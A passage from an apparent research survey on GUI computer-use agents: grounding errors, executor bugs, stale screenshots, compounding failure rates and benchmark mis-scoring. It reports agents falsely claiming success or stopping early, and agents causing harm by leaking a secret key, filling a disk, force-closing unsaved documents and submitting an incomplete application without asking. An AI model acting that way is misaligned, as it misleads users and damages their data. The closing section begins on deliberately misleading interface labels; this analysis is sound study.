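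Gou and colleagues checked samples of failures by hand and attributed fewer than 10% of those on Multimodal-Mind2Web and AndroidControl to UGround, and the rest to the planner. The planner's most common mistake was to write a good description of the wrong element. Working from pixels removes the risk of a false label in the map, but the planner can still misunderstand what a button is for.

UGround also depends partly on developers' labels, because many of the descriptions in its training data came from web pages' own image descriptions and accessibility labels. An occasional wrong label among millions probably does little harm, but a common mistake could teach the model the wrong meaning for an icon.

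Maps help because they contain information that a screenshot lacks or makes hard to read. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues blurred the target in the screenshot but left the structure correct, two models recovered the right value 95% and 100% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% without the structure. In the advertising study, Operator never found a discount code in a video, because no single frame showed both the shop's name and the discount code. Agents that read the page's code found the discount code once Nitu and colleagues added a hidden text version. With a rotating set of pictures, however, Operator used the controls to reach the right one every time, while two of the three code-reading agents often moved on before it appeared.

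Takeshita and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally: screenshots give more context, text gives more precise locations, and using both takes more resources. There is some evidence that the combination can be more accurate, which would make the extra resources easier to justify.

*GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives general-purpose models a screenshot and a list of the text and components that other programs detected in it. The model uses the list to decide which part of the screen to enlarge, and repeats this until it is ready to click. The system then marks the proposed point on the image and asks the same model whether the point fits the instruction. If it doesn't, the search starts again from the full screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the method raised GPT-5.5's score from 74.8% to 87.9% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 57.4% to 82.3%.

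In GUI-Lens, the list is only a hint about where to look. The model can click anywhere in the image, whereas in set-of-mark prompting it can't choose an element that has no number. This freedom should also make a wrong entry less dangerous, though Fu and colleagues took their lists from the same screenshot and did not plant false labels. The overall gain combines the effects of the list, the zooming and the checking, so it doesn't show how much the list helped.

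Adding text to the instruction doesn't always help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had a model such as Qwen2.5-VL describe the screen's layout and added its description, but accuracy did not improve significantly, and the description sometimes caused new errors. This may be because Qwen2.5-VL was poor at locating small elements. The versions that Xie, Deng and colleagues tested scored between 25.9% and 47.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

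An agent that has both a map and a screenshot can at least compare them. *Tactile* recommends stronger checks that the accessibility data agrees with the text and other visual evidence on the screen. For a button with a word on it, a program could compare the label with the word it reads from the screenshot. The bin has no word on it, so checking its label requires a model that can recognise the icon and that goes by the icon when the map disagrees.

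## From the chosen element to the delivered click

Suppose an agent has read the invoice window correctly and chosen e6, the Download button for April. The executor still has to turn that choice into a point or a node on the screen, and the operating system has to pass the click to a window.

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, collected failures in the tools of real agents, meaning the executor, the code that captures the screen, and the code that reports results back to the model.

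### 335 failures in 40 open-source agents

The researchers searched GitHub and kept 40 agents from about 500 projects. Each had to carry out real tasks, contain code for reading and operating a screen, and have enough bug reports to study. Sixteen of the agents work on websites, 17 on desktops and seven on phones. To observe the screen, 58% use only screenshots, 15% only structural descriptions such as the document tree, and 27% both.

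The 40 projects had about 2,000 bug reports, which the researchers filtered by keyword, with a language model and by hand to get 208 candidates. They examined the discussion and the fix for each closed report. For the open reports, they wrote 62 tasks based on the reported problems and ran each task 20 times. They confirmed 99 defects this way, then looked for the same defects in the other projects and counted every case they could reproduce. This brought the total to 335 failures, which they published as a library called MALVA.

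The total therefore shows how widely known mistakes recur across projects. It can't show how often a click goes wrong. Shao and colleagues sorted the failures by the phase in which the first mistake happened:

| Phase | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen and grounding the target | 88 | 26.3% |
| Planning the next step | 104 | 31.0% |
| Carrying out the action | 82 | 24.5% |
| Reporting the result to the model | 61 | 18.2% |

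Only a minority of the planning failures are bad decisions by the model. The rest include code that keeps repeating an action after the screen has stopped responding, and code that sends the model more text than it can accept. One project could extract more than 530,000 tokens from a single web page for a model with a limit of 128,000.

The 88 observation failures include more than wrong clicks. The study's averages per project imply that about 39 were grounding errors, in which the tools tied a valid target to the wrong place or rejected it. Another 35 involved elements or successes that didn't exist, such as an agent reporting that it had saved a file it never wrote. In the other 14, the tools left out something that affected the next action, such as a table column the agent could have reached by scrolling sideways. Grounding errors in this narrow sense were therefore about 12% of all failures.

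Incorrect behaviour appeared in 86.6% of the 335 failures. In 119 cases, more than a third, the agent did the wrong thing without a crash or any other signal that stopped it. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software libraries for building agents, where crashes made up 5.5% of the sampled bugs, compared with 51.4% in deep-learning libraries. A developer who tests an agent only for crashes will miss many of its faults.

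The true share of silent failures may be higher than in this sample, because bugs are reported only when somebody notices them, and silent failures are the hardest to notice. The projects were also young and mostly small. Almost two thirds were less than a year old, and half had no more than 438 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. One of them, UI-TARS-desktop, comes from ByteDance, a large technology company, but the developers of the commercial agents that most people use keep the code private. They may have fixed these faults, or their agents may have others that outsiders can't find by reading the code.

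### Identifiers that match nothing

AppAgent, a phone agent, refers to elements by number. In one failure, the model output a tap on element 70 when the agent had detected only 66 elements. The code tried to look up item 70 in its list and stopped with an error. The invalid number came from the model, but Shao and colleagues count this as a tool failure because the code should have checked that the element existed.

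If the four invoice buttons are numbered 1 to 4 and the right answer is 3, a model that answers 5 causes an error, which is a fairly good outcome because the phone receives no tap. A model that answers 4 deletes the April invoice. Checking that the number is on the list catches only the first mistake.

An identifier can also be on the list when its element isn't on the screen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier manual check of the Android screens in Rico, which found that 10.6% of the nodes had no valid counterpart on the screen and 37.4% of screens had at least one such "ghost". They then showed four open models a screenshot and the matching structure for each of 114 elements that two people agreed were absent. Three models reported the ghost as visible 75% to 99% of the time, and the fourth did so 19% of the time.

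The OK button left in the tree after a "Delete this invoice?" pop-up closes is one such ghost. If the agent chooses it and the executor clicks the centre of its recorded box, the click goes to whatever is now at that spot.

### Overlays, covered buttons and keyboard focus

A user asked UI-TARS-desktop to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent minimised its main window but kept a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. It was able to type the message because nothing covered the text field. It then clicked the correct coordinates for the send button, but the status window was in front of the button and received the click, so WhatsApp never sent the message.

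The screenshot couldn't have revealed this fault because it records the colour of each point, and the button looks the same through a transparent window. But the operating system sends the click to the window on top. The developers could avoid the problem by hiding the status window during each click or by making it ignore the mouse.

LaVague, a web agent, checks whether elements are covered, but the check is too strict. It rejected a usable button because something covered its centre, although other parts were exposed. Suppose a badge 10 pixels square sits in the middle of April's Download button. It covers 100 of the button's 576 square pixels, and a click anywhere on the other 83% would work. Rejecting the button is safer than clicking the badge, but the agent can't complete the download unless it finds another way. Testing several points inside the box would find the exposed part.

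Keystrokes have no coordinates and go to whichever field or window has keyboard focus, meaning the one currently accepting input. AppAgent sometimes typed a message before activating the chat's input field, and another agent typed a social media query before bringing the browser to the front. In both cases the text was right, but the code hadn't checked which field or window had focus.

An agent called desktop-agent once pressed Escape to close a dialog. Its user could also stop the program at any time by pressing Escape, so the program treated its own keystroke as the user's and ended the run.

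### Coordinates for a different screen size

Clevrr-Computer, a desktop agent, has a tool that tells the model the size of the screen. It always gives 1920 × 1080, whatever the real size. If the model then answers in that frame, the executor has to convert the answer before clicking:

$$x_{\text{click}} = x_{\text{model}} \times \frac{W_{\text{screen}}}{W_{\text{reported}}}$$

Here $W_{\text{screen}}$ is the real width and $W_{\text{reported}}$ is the width given to the model. Suppose the real screen is 2560 pixels wide, the reported width is 1920, and the target is at x = 1800. In the reported frame, the target is at 1800 × 1920/2560 = 1350. Multiplying 1350 by 2560/1920 converts it back to 1800. Without this conversion, the executor clicks at 1350, 450 pixels too far to the left.

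The error is a quarter of the target's distance from the left edge, so it is 640 pixels at the right edge and almost zero at the left edge. A developer who tests the agent on a menu in the top left corner may therefore conclude that it works.

In the invoice window, the mistake could look like a reasonable action. Suppose the window is in the top left corner of a 2560 × 1440 screen, and the vertical coordinate shrinks in the same proportion as the horizontal one. The click meant for April's Download button at (692, 160) then lands at (519, 120), in the middle of the March row. Depending on the program, that could select or open the March invoice.

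On a laptop screen 1366 pixels wide, the error goes the other way. A target at x = 1000 appears at about 1406 in the reported frame, past the right edge of the real screen. A check that the point lies within the display would at least catch this click.

The model also has to use the coordinate frame that the executor expects. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, a study of agents on changing screens, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that one of their two models, Qwen3.8-27B, gave coordinates for a different resolution until its instructions included the screenshot's size. Anthropic's Claude models give coordinates in the display size that the developer declares, so declaring the wrong size can shift every click even if the screenshot is fine.

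Rounding can also cause smaller mismatches. Part of UI-TARS-desktop is written in JavaScript, which rounds 2.5 up to 3, and part in Python, which rounds it to the even number 2. The one-pixel difference rarely matters on a button 24 pixels wide. Another agent in the study, autoMate, caused a larger mismatch by replacing a requested scroll of 200 pixels with its own setting of 500, so an agent that clicked without checking the screen again would miss by 300 pixels.

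### When the screen changes before the click

A click at correctly converted coordinates can still miss if the screen changes after the agent takes its screenshot, while it is deciding what to do. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

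If a May invoice appears at the top of the list during that delay and pushes the other rows down by 40 pixels, a click meant for April's Download button lands on March's.

Su and colleagues measured how often the screen changes like this. They ran two models on 100 OSWorld tasks, three times each, and recorded the screen ten times a second. With the larger model, the screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action on 17.4% of steps. They counted a change as noticeable if it covered at least 0.04% of the screen, about the area of a small icon, and ignored blinking cursors and the clock.

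Most of those changes were elsewhere on the screen. The area around the target changed in only 1.2% of actions aimed at a particular point. The smaller model's figures were almost the same, at 17.2% and 1.1%. An executor that cancelled a click after any change on the screen would therefore cancel many clicks unnecessarily.

OSWorld's desktop programs mostly stay still, so 1.2% is probably too low for busy websites. Su and colleagues also tested 49 web tasks with live dashboards, rotating pictures and games. The target area changed in 15.9% of targeted actions without their check before each click, and in 3.6% with it. These tasks were chosen because the pages keep changing, so 15.9% is probably too high for ordinary browsing.

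Neither figure is a rate of wrong clicks, because a target counts as changed if at least 5% of the small area around it looks different, and a button that has only changed colour still works. But in a colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to produce a click on a blue-green square, and by then the squares had rotated, so the click would have hit an orange one.

Some screenshots are out of date almost as soon as the agent takes them. On 9.6% of the OSWorld steps, the larger model acted on a screenshot taken while the screen was still changing. This can happen when a tool reports success too early. Shao and colleagues describe an agent called cua that reported a key press as complete before the operating system had finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state.

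In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether clicks on moving targets miss because the agent is slow or because it uses an old position. Their agent had to click a balloon moving across the screen at 4, 8 or 16 pixels per second. They kept the response time the same and changed only the position used for the click. The agent missed in every trial when it used the balloon's original position and hit in every trial when it used the latest one. The same thing happened when a banner appeared after two seconds and pushed a button out of place.

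Asking the model to look again can cause a miss. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click still hit it every time, but restarting the model after the balloon had moved added so much delay that the agent always missed. An updated position also can't help if the target moves after the executor has sent the click. Chen and Wang wrote a separate update rule for each task, so their results are better evidence of the cause than of a general remedy.

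Binding the click to an element is a more general way to cope with movement. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on web pages that changed while the agents were planning. In five cases the layout changed, for example when an advertisement loaded late and took the place of the item the agent meant to buy. The researchers had seen the same thing on the Forbes homepage, where a late advertisement partly covered the area a reader would click.

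All seven agents that clicked by coordinates failed in all five cases, while the three that acted on elements failed in none. Reading the page's structure didn't protect Midscene, one of the seven, because it still clicks by coordinates. If an element has disappeared, an action bound to it usually fails instead of hitting something else, which gives the agent a chance to notice.

Element references don't help when the button stays the same but the result of clicking it changes. In another test, the task was to buy a ticket if the price was at most $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided, and all ten agents failed. Jiang and colleagues timed the changes to occur during the planning period, so these results show which designs are vulnerable, not how often such changes happen.

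An executor can also number its snapshots of the page and refuse any action based on an old one. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on different devices, tested such a check in a browser. The check rejected actions based on a snapshot that a newer one had replaced. But when the page changed without a new snapshot, the old one still counted as current, and the outdated action went through.

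### A program that looks for missing checks

Many of the failures in MALVA happen because a tool's code doesn't check something it could have checked before acting. Shao and colleagues therefore built MalvaGuard, which analyzes an agent's code without running it. MalvaGuard finds where the code calls a model, reads the screen or carries out an action. It then searches the same function, and helper functions in the same file, for a suitable check, and warns if it finds none.

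MalvaGuard correctly flagged a function in the web agent Skyvern that tells the browser to act and immediately returns "completed" without looking at the page again.

The researchers tried MalvaGuard on 20 agents that weren't in the original 40. They had already found 112 defects in these agents through bug reports, code changes and test runs. MalvaGuard reported 150 defects, of which 86 matched the known ones, for a precision of 57.3%. It missed the other 26 known defects, so its recall was 76.8%. Some of the 64 unmatched reports could be real defects that nobody had noticed, but others were false alarms. In Skyvern, for example, MalvaGuard flagged a short pause after an Escape key press as a missing check, although other code already handled a failure at that point.

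It found every known defect of some types, such as code that can't parse a slightly unusual request from the model. The missing check for those defects belongs right beside the code that needs it. Grounding errors are harder to find because the necessary check often spans several parts of the program. One file might set the screen width given to the model at 1920 pixels, while another passes the model's coordinates to the mouse without converting them. Each file can look correct on its own, and the mistake becomes visible only when someone reads the two together.

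## How one wrong action affects the rest of a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to download the April invoice, email it to an accountant and mark April as paid. The agent clicks the Download button in the March row by mistake. The program saves a file and shows "Download complete", as it would have for the April invoice. The agent attaches the newest download to an email, sends it and marks April as paid. It made only one wrong click, and every later action would have been right with the correct file, but the accountant now has the March invoice.

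A wrong click leads to further errors in this way when the new screen looks like progress. If the agent had clicked the gap between two buttons, nothing would have happened, and it could have tried again. If it had clicked Delete, a "Delete this invoice?" pop-up might have alerted it to the mistake.

Telling progress from mere change is hard even with a recording of the whole task. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step of recorded runs. They gave whole runs to GPT-5.6 Sol and compared its labels with the human ones. The model's average F1 was 94.3% for judging whether a step had completed a subgoal, close to a second person's 97.6%. It scored 74.7% for judging whether a step had made progress, compared with 94.1% for the second person. Progress is partly a matter of opinion, because a step can add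 both a feature and a bug to a program. An agent still has to make this judgement during a task, without seeing what happens next.

### Nineteen data grids

*MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on materials science software. The best model completed only 25% of the tasks that involved operating a program with a mouse and keyboard. One failed run, by ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8, shows how misclicks can accumulate.

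The agent had to arrange two measurements for comparison in Avantage, a program for analysing X-ray spectra. Avantage has several toolbars with similar icons, and the agent kept clicking icons that opened a new data grid. By step 20 it had loaded one measurement and was looking at Data Grid 14. By step 40 it had opened 19 grids but had never selected both measurements or found the comparison layout. It reached its limit of 50 steps without finishing the task.

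Every one of those misclicks changed the screen, so a program that checked only for a change would have counted each as a successful action.

Wu and colleagues inspected this model's runs by hand and found at least one grounding error in about 30% of those that used a graphical interface. The agent corrected itself in half of these runs, so grounding errors caused about 15% of the inspected runs to fail. The model failed 76% of graphical-interface tasks overall. If the inspected runs were typical, unrecovered grounding errors explain about a fifth of these failures.

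An agent can also form a false belief without misclicking. In another Avantage task, the same agent had to import a measurement and switch on a stacked graph. It declared the task finished after six steps, with the workspace still empty, because the "Display Modes" tab was highlighted, as it is by default. Stopping too early was common across the models. When an agent ended a run itself, it had left at least one requirement unmet 40% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

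In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person could rescue runs that had gone wrong. Their system displays the agent's plan and lets the user correct it partway through. They chose 38 hard tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a version of OSWorld with checked tasks and scoring. Working alone, the agent failed or only partly completed 26. When the paper's first author stepped in, about twice per task, the agent fully completed 17 of the 26 and partly completed another six.

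In four of the 26 runs, an early planning error had caused later steps to go wrong. Two of those four still failed with help, compared with one of the other 22. The sample is tiny and the helper was an expert, but the results fit the idea that recovery gets harder once later steps depend on the mistake.

### A formula for long tasks

Let $e$ be the chance that a step goes wrong and $r$ the chance that the agent recovers from the error. A step then does lasting damage with probability $e(1-r)$, and a task of $n$ steps succeeds only if none of them does:

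$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1 - r)\bigr)^n$$

The table shows the result when one step in 100 goes wrong. A typical OSWorld task takes about 30 steps. The longer length, 318, is the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made per task in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks.

| Errors from which the agent recovers | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
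|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| 50% | 86% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% |

Only the product $e(1-r)$ matters, so an agent gains as much by learning to recover from 90% of its errors as by making a tenth as many. The middle row is close to what Wu and colleagues observed. Their agent recovered about half the time. If 30% of runs contain at least one grounding error and a run takes about 40 steps, the error rate is about 0.9% per step.

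The formula makes several assumptions that don't hold in real tasks. One is that every step is equally likely to go wrong, but an agent can only misclick when it clicks. In OSWorld 2.0, clicks made up 27.4% of the agents' actions, and much of the rest was terminal commands, keyboard shortcuts and waiting. At that rate, 318 calls would include about 87 clicks. With a 1% error rate per click and no recovery, the success rate would be 42%, compared with 4% if all 318 calls carried the same risk.

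It also assumes that errors are independent. In *GUITAR*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) grouped screens that serve the same purpose and counted where eight agents failed in three Android apps and three websites. On average, 20% of the groups accounted for 60.4% of the failures. Some of this concentration reflects where agents spend their time, since the most visited quarter of the groups took about half of all steps in three of the six apps and websites. But success rates also varied widely between screens of the same app.

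The formula can underestimate the success rate when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose half of all tasks avoid the difficult screens and have no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 50% of 318-step tasks would succeed without any recovery, because the error-free tasks would all succeed and almost none of the others would.

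The formula also assumes that the agent is equally likely to recover from every mistake, although a click on an empty area is much easier to notice than a download from the wrong row. It counts every unrecovered error as fatal, although some do no harm and others spoil only part of the result. The formula is useful for showing how a small error rate makes longer tasks more likely to fail, but it can't predict an agent's score.

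### Scores on short and long tasks

Agents now complete more than 80% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% for an agent that works from screenshots alone and uses only a mouse and keyboard.

Agents score lower on longer tasks. Tasks in OSWorld-Pro average 9.2 subgoals, and the agent has to complete each one before it can attempt the next. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

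The drop is far larger in OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails change what the claim should contain. The table shows results with a limit of 500 steps. The partial score gives credit for each requirement that the final result meets.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Tool calls per task |
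|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 |

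An agent that performs several actions per step sees the result only after the last one, so an early mistake could make the actions after it go wrong. But both Opus models completed slightly more tasks when they performed several actions per step. Either such mistakes were rare or the benefits outweighed them.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much of the drop could come from task length alone. The leading agents score 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld, which over 30 steps corresponds to a lasting error on 0.6% to 0.8% of steps. Opus 4.7's score of 13.9% over 318 calls corresponds to 0.6%. So the agents could be just as reliable at each step of the long tasks and still fail most of them.

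Length explains only part of the difficulty. Just 11.1% of the tasks that a person could finish in under 30 minutes were also easy for the agents. One task required closing a pop-up that kept moving, which a person would hardly notice as a difficulty, but the agent's screenshot was out of date by the time it clicked.

XLANG Lab concludes that the agents mostly fail for reasons other than basic control of the interface. They lose track of requirements, miss messages that arrive during the task, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check their work. This conclusion comes from reading the agents' runs, and XLANG Lab doesn't report what share of failures wrong clicks caused. The agents could also do much of their work without clicking. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, and Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the visible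 interface. This gave them fewer chances to misclick, so the conclusion may not hold for an agent that has to do everything through the screen.

The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Since most runs ended with requirements unmet, it is more likely that the agents missed many mistakes or left them uncorrected than that they made few.

### Runs that a benchmark wrongly fails

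Some of the failures in these scores are not the agent's fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed each run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed every run on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the others.

They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected the result. In seven, the task was impossible or the environment was broken. In one OSWorld task, for example, the agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. In another five runs, the evidence was unclear.

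| Benchmark | Runs audited | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% |

These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. If the OSWorld figure held for an agent that scores 83.5%, benchmark errors would account for about 3 of the 16.5 points it loses. That share could be higher for today's best agents, because they would still fail the broken tasks.

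Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't find runs that a benchmark had wrongly passed, which can include a wrong click. If an agent deletes the March invoice by accident and then downloads the April one, a scoring program that checks only for the April file will report success. Asking a language model to judge the run instead may not help. *OpenComputer* (2026), which describes a set of 1,000 desktop tasks, compares the two methods and warns that judgements based on screenshots can miss small but serious errors. A program that inspects the software's final state can detect such errors if it includes the right check.

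### How much failure starts with a wrong click

After removing the wrong and unclear verdicts, Dong and colleagues had 122 genuine failures. They assigned each one to the earliest mistake that made the run fail. Venkatesan and colleagues also sorted their 26 unsuccessful runs by cause, but allowed a run to have more than one.

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that operate programs through the screen with agents that use text commands. They assigned one main cause of failure to each of 80 randomly sampled failed screen runs by GPT-5.4. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.4-mini and had a language model mark which of four causes applied to each run.

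| Study | Sample | Grounding errors | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 122 failures on five benchmarks | 7.4% | Verification and feedback, 39.3% |
| Venkatesan and colleagues | 26 failed or partial runs on OSWorld-Verified | 19% | Drifting off course, 46% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 80 failures in 18 desktop programs | no separate category | Carrying out the workflow, 61.3% |
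| Choi and colleagues | OSWorld, 316 tasks | 27.5% | Misunderstanding the task or next step, 82.6% |
| Choi and colleagues | WebForge, 50 tasks | 70.0% | Grounding errors, 70.0% |

On desktop tasks, grounding errors are a minority in every study that counted them. Planning errors and failures to check the result are more common. In Dong and colleagues' audit, planning accounted for 35.2% of failures, nearly as many as verification and feedback. In the largest single group, 29.5%, agents kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

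WebForge is the exception. Choi and colleagues attribute its high rate to web pages with many small targets close together. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and larger models would probably hit more of those targets. But the result shows that the importance of grounding depends heavily on the interface. An agent that rarely misses in a word processor may miss often on a crowded booking page.

### One mistake in four classification schemes

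The studies also differ in what they count as a grounding error. Choi and colleagues use the label only when the agent's written reasoning names the right target and the click misses it. Dong and colleagues also include cases where the agent's intention was sensible but it selected the wrong control. Venkatesan and colleagues split wrong-element selections into grounding failures, which appeared in five runs, and perception errors, which appeared in seven. If no run had both, an agent with the right intention chose the wrong element in 12 of the 26 runs, or 46%.

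The agent downloaded March's invoice instead of April's and then emailed it. Under Dong and colleagues' scheme, this would probably be a grounding error, because the click on the wrong row came first. Choi and colleagues' judge might label it as misreading the screen, and might add a second label because the agent assumed that the step had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues would have to classify it as either a failure to find the right control or a failure to carry out the workflow. Someone who looked only at the end of the run would say that the agent should have opened the file before sending it.

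These descriptions can all be true. In the formula, lasting damage requires both an error and a failure to recover, so preventing either would save the task. Researchers who look for the first mistake will tend to blame the click, while those who look for what the agent should have noticed will blame the missing check. The shares therefore don't show how many tasks better grounding would save.

Some grounding errors may also be recorded under other categories. If an agent repeatedly clicks just beside a button, the screen doesn't change, and a reviewer may record a useless repetition without seeing that the clicks missed. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, such a run should count as a grounding failure, but only if the reviewer notices the miss. If all 36 of their repetition cases had begun with a missed click, grounding would account for 37% of the failures instead of 7.4%. The true share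 is probably much closer to 7.4%, since at least some of these agents, like the one clicking "ALL RESULTS", hit their intended targets.

Reviewers often disagree about causes. Dong and colleagues measured agreement between two language models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.71 for whether the verdict was right but only 0.41 for the cause. Zhou and colleagues warn that their categories overlap. For example, an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the workflow, or fail to finish the workflow because it never finds the menu.

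None of the four schemes has a category for a wrong label in an interface map. If a wrong label leads an agent to click the wrong button, a reviewer who sees only the screenshots and the click would blame the agent. So the shares above can't show how many failures come from faulty maps. Many of the agents in these studies also had no map and worked from screenshots.

Rerunning tasks with one change gives better evidence about causes than reading old runs. Zhou and colleagues reran 176 tasks with step-by-step instructions, including which menus to open and when to save. If GPT-5.4 had been failing mainly because it didn't know the steps, the instructions should have helped a lot. Its success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task, although it worked about 20% faster. So the large share of workflow failures in their sample doesn't mean that the agent lacked a plan. Even with instructions,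 it had to find each control, keep track of the program's state and get through a long series of actions.

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent advice only on the screens where it often failed. This raised the share of correct steps by a modest average of 2.8 percentage points, while giving advice on every screen lowered it by 3.2 points. In a stricter test, on recordings they had not used to find the difficult screens, the average gain was 1.88 points.

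A change that reduces one kind of failure can also increase another. When Choi and colleagues gave their agent full screenshots from earlier successful runs, misunderstandings of the task on OSWorld fell from 82.6% to 75.0% of runs, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. They suggest that the extra images distracted the agent from small targets. Another possibility is that an agent with a better plan gets further, and so has more chances to misclick.

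### When one task supplies the next

Attribution is hardest when one part of a job produces the input for another. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *JARVISGUI*, built a benchmark from such chains, in which an agent might edit a file on a computer and then use it on a phone. They represent each job as a graph $\mathcal{G}$. Each node $v$ is a smaller task, and an arrow from one task to another means that the second uses the first one's output. The whole job succeeds only if every check $\phi$ on every task passes:

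$$\text{Success}(\mathcal{G}) \iff \forall v,\ \forall \phi \in \Phi_v:\ \phi(s^{v}_{\text{final}}) = 1$$

Here $\Phi_v$ is the set of checks for task $v$, and $s^{v}_{\text{final}}$ is the state of the device when that task ends.

In the invoice example, the download and the email are separate tasks, each with its own check. An agent that downloads March's invoice instead of April's fails the first check. If it then attaches that file to an otherwise correct email, it fails the second check too. Counting failed checks would suggest that the agent is bad at both downloading files and sending emails, but it made only one mistake. If the agent gives up after the download, the email is never sent, and the run provides no evidence about whether the agent could have sent it.

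The benchmark assigns a type, such as spreadsheet or ordinary file, to each input and output, so that its makers can join only tasks with compatible types. Checking types can't catch an error like this one, because both invoices are the same type of file.

Chen and colleagues included 50 cross-device jobs whose tasks depend on each other and 50 whose tasks don't. If the tasks are otherwise equally hard, comparing the two groups can give some idea of how much the dependence itself reduces performance. To find which task caused a particular failure, a researcher could rerun the second task with the correct file.

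### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

A success rate counts every failure equally, but a user may care more about what the agent did along the way. The agent in Avantage opened 19 unwanted data grids, which someone could close. Emailing an invoice to the wrong person also counts as one failed task, but nobody can reliably recall the email.

A mistake is reversible if the agent or the user can restore the earlier state with reasonable effort. This often depends on timing. A deleted invoice may be recoverable from a recycle bin until the program empties it, and an overwritten cell is easy to restore until someone saves and closes the file. The March download was harmless until the agent attached it to an email. The longer an agent works from a false assumption, the more likely a reversible mistake is to become permanent.

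Recovery improves the odds of finishing a task but does nothing about damage that is already permanent. If $q$ is the share of errors that the agent can't undo, the chance of at least one such error over $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{irreversible error}) = 1 - (1 - eq)^n$$

The recovery rate $r$ doesn't appear. Suppose again that one step in 100 goes wrong, and that one error in 100 is irreversible ($q = 0.01$). Over 318 steps, the chance of an irreversible error is about 3%. This value of $q$ is made up, and it would be much higher for an agent that handles payments than for one that only reads web pages. To lower this risk, the agent has to make fewer errors or catch them before it acts, for example by asking the user to confirm.

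XLANG Lab added checks for harmful side effects to some of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. In one, an agent uploaded a project to a shared code site as asked, but included a file containing a secret access key. The owner can cancel the key and issue a new one, but can't take back copies other people have made. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. Deleting the files would free the space, but wouldn't undo any crashes or data loss the full disk had already caused in other programs.

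These agents carried out the actions they intended but overlooked the consequences, so better grounding would not have prevented their mistakes. The same is true of an agent that met an unexpected prompt and repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close, ignoring warnings that it should recover unsaved documents.

Wrong beliefs can also lead an agent to submit something too soon. One OSWorld 2.0 task was to complete an application for a visa document, but the financial evidence was missing. Weaker agents submitted the application without it, although they could have asked the user. A reviewer may reject the application, and the applicant then has to start again.

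An agent that never finds the submit button and one that submits the wrong form get the same main OSWorld 2.0 score, because neither completed the task. The one that submitted the wrong form may even get a higher partial score because it met more of the other requirements.

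## Interfaces labelled to mislead an agent

The faults in the map described so far happen by accident, when a developer leaves out a label, a captioner misreads an icon, or a page moves. People who can put text or pictures on a screen can also cause them on purpose.

### Who writes each part of the map

The agent receives an interface map as one piece of text, but the information in it comes from several sources. In the invoice window, the browser or operating system measures the bounding boxes, the program that builds the map assigns the identifiers, and the developers of the invoice software chose the word "Download". If suppliers can name the invoices they send, the label "April invoice" came from a supplier.

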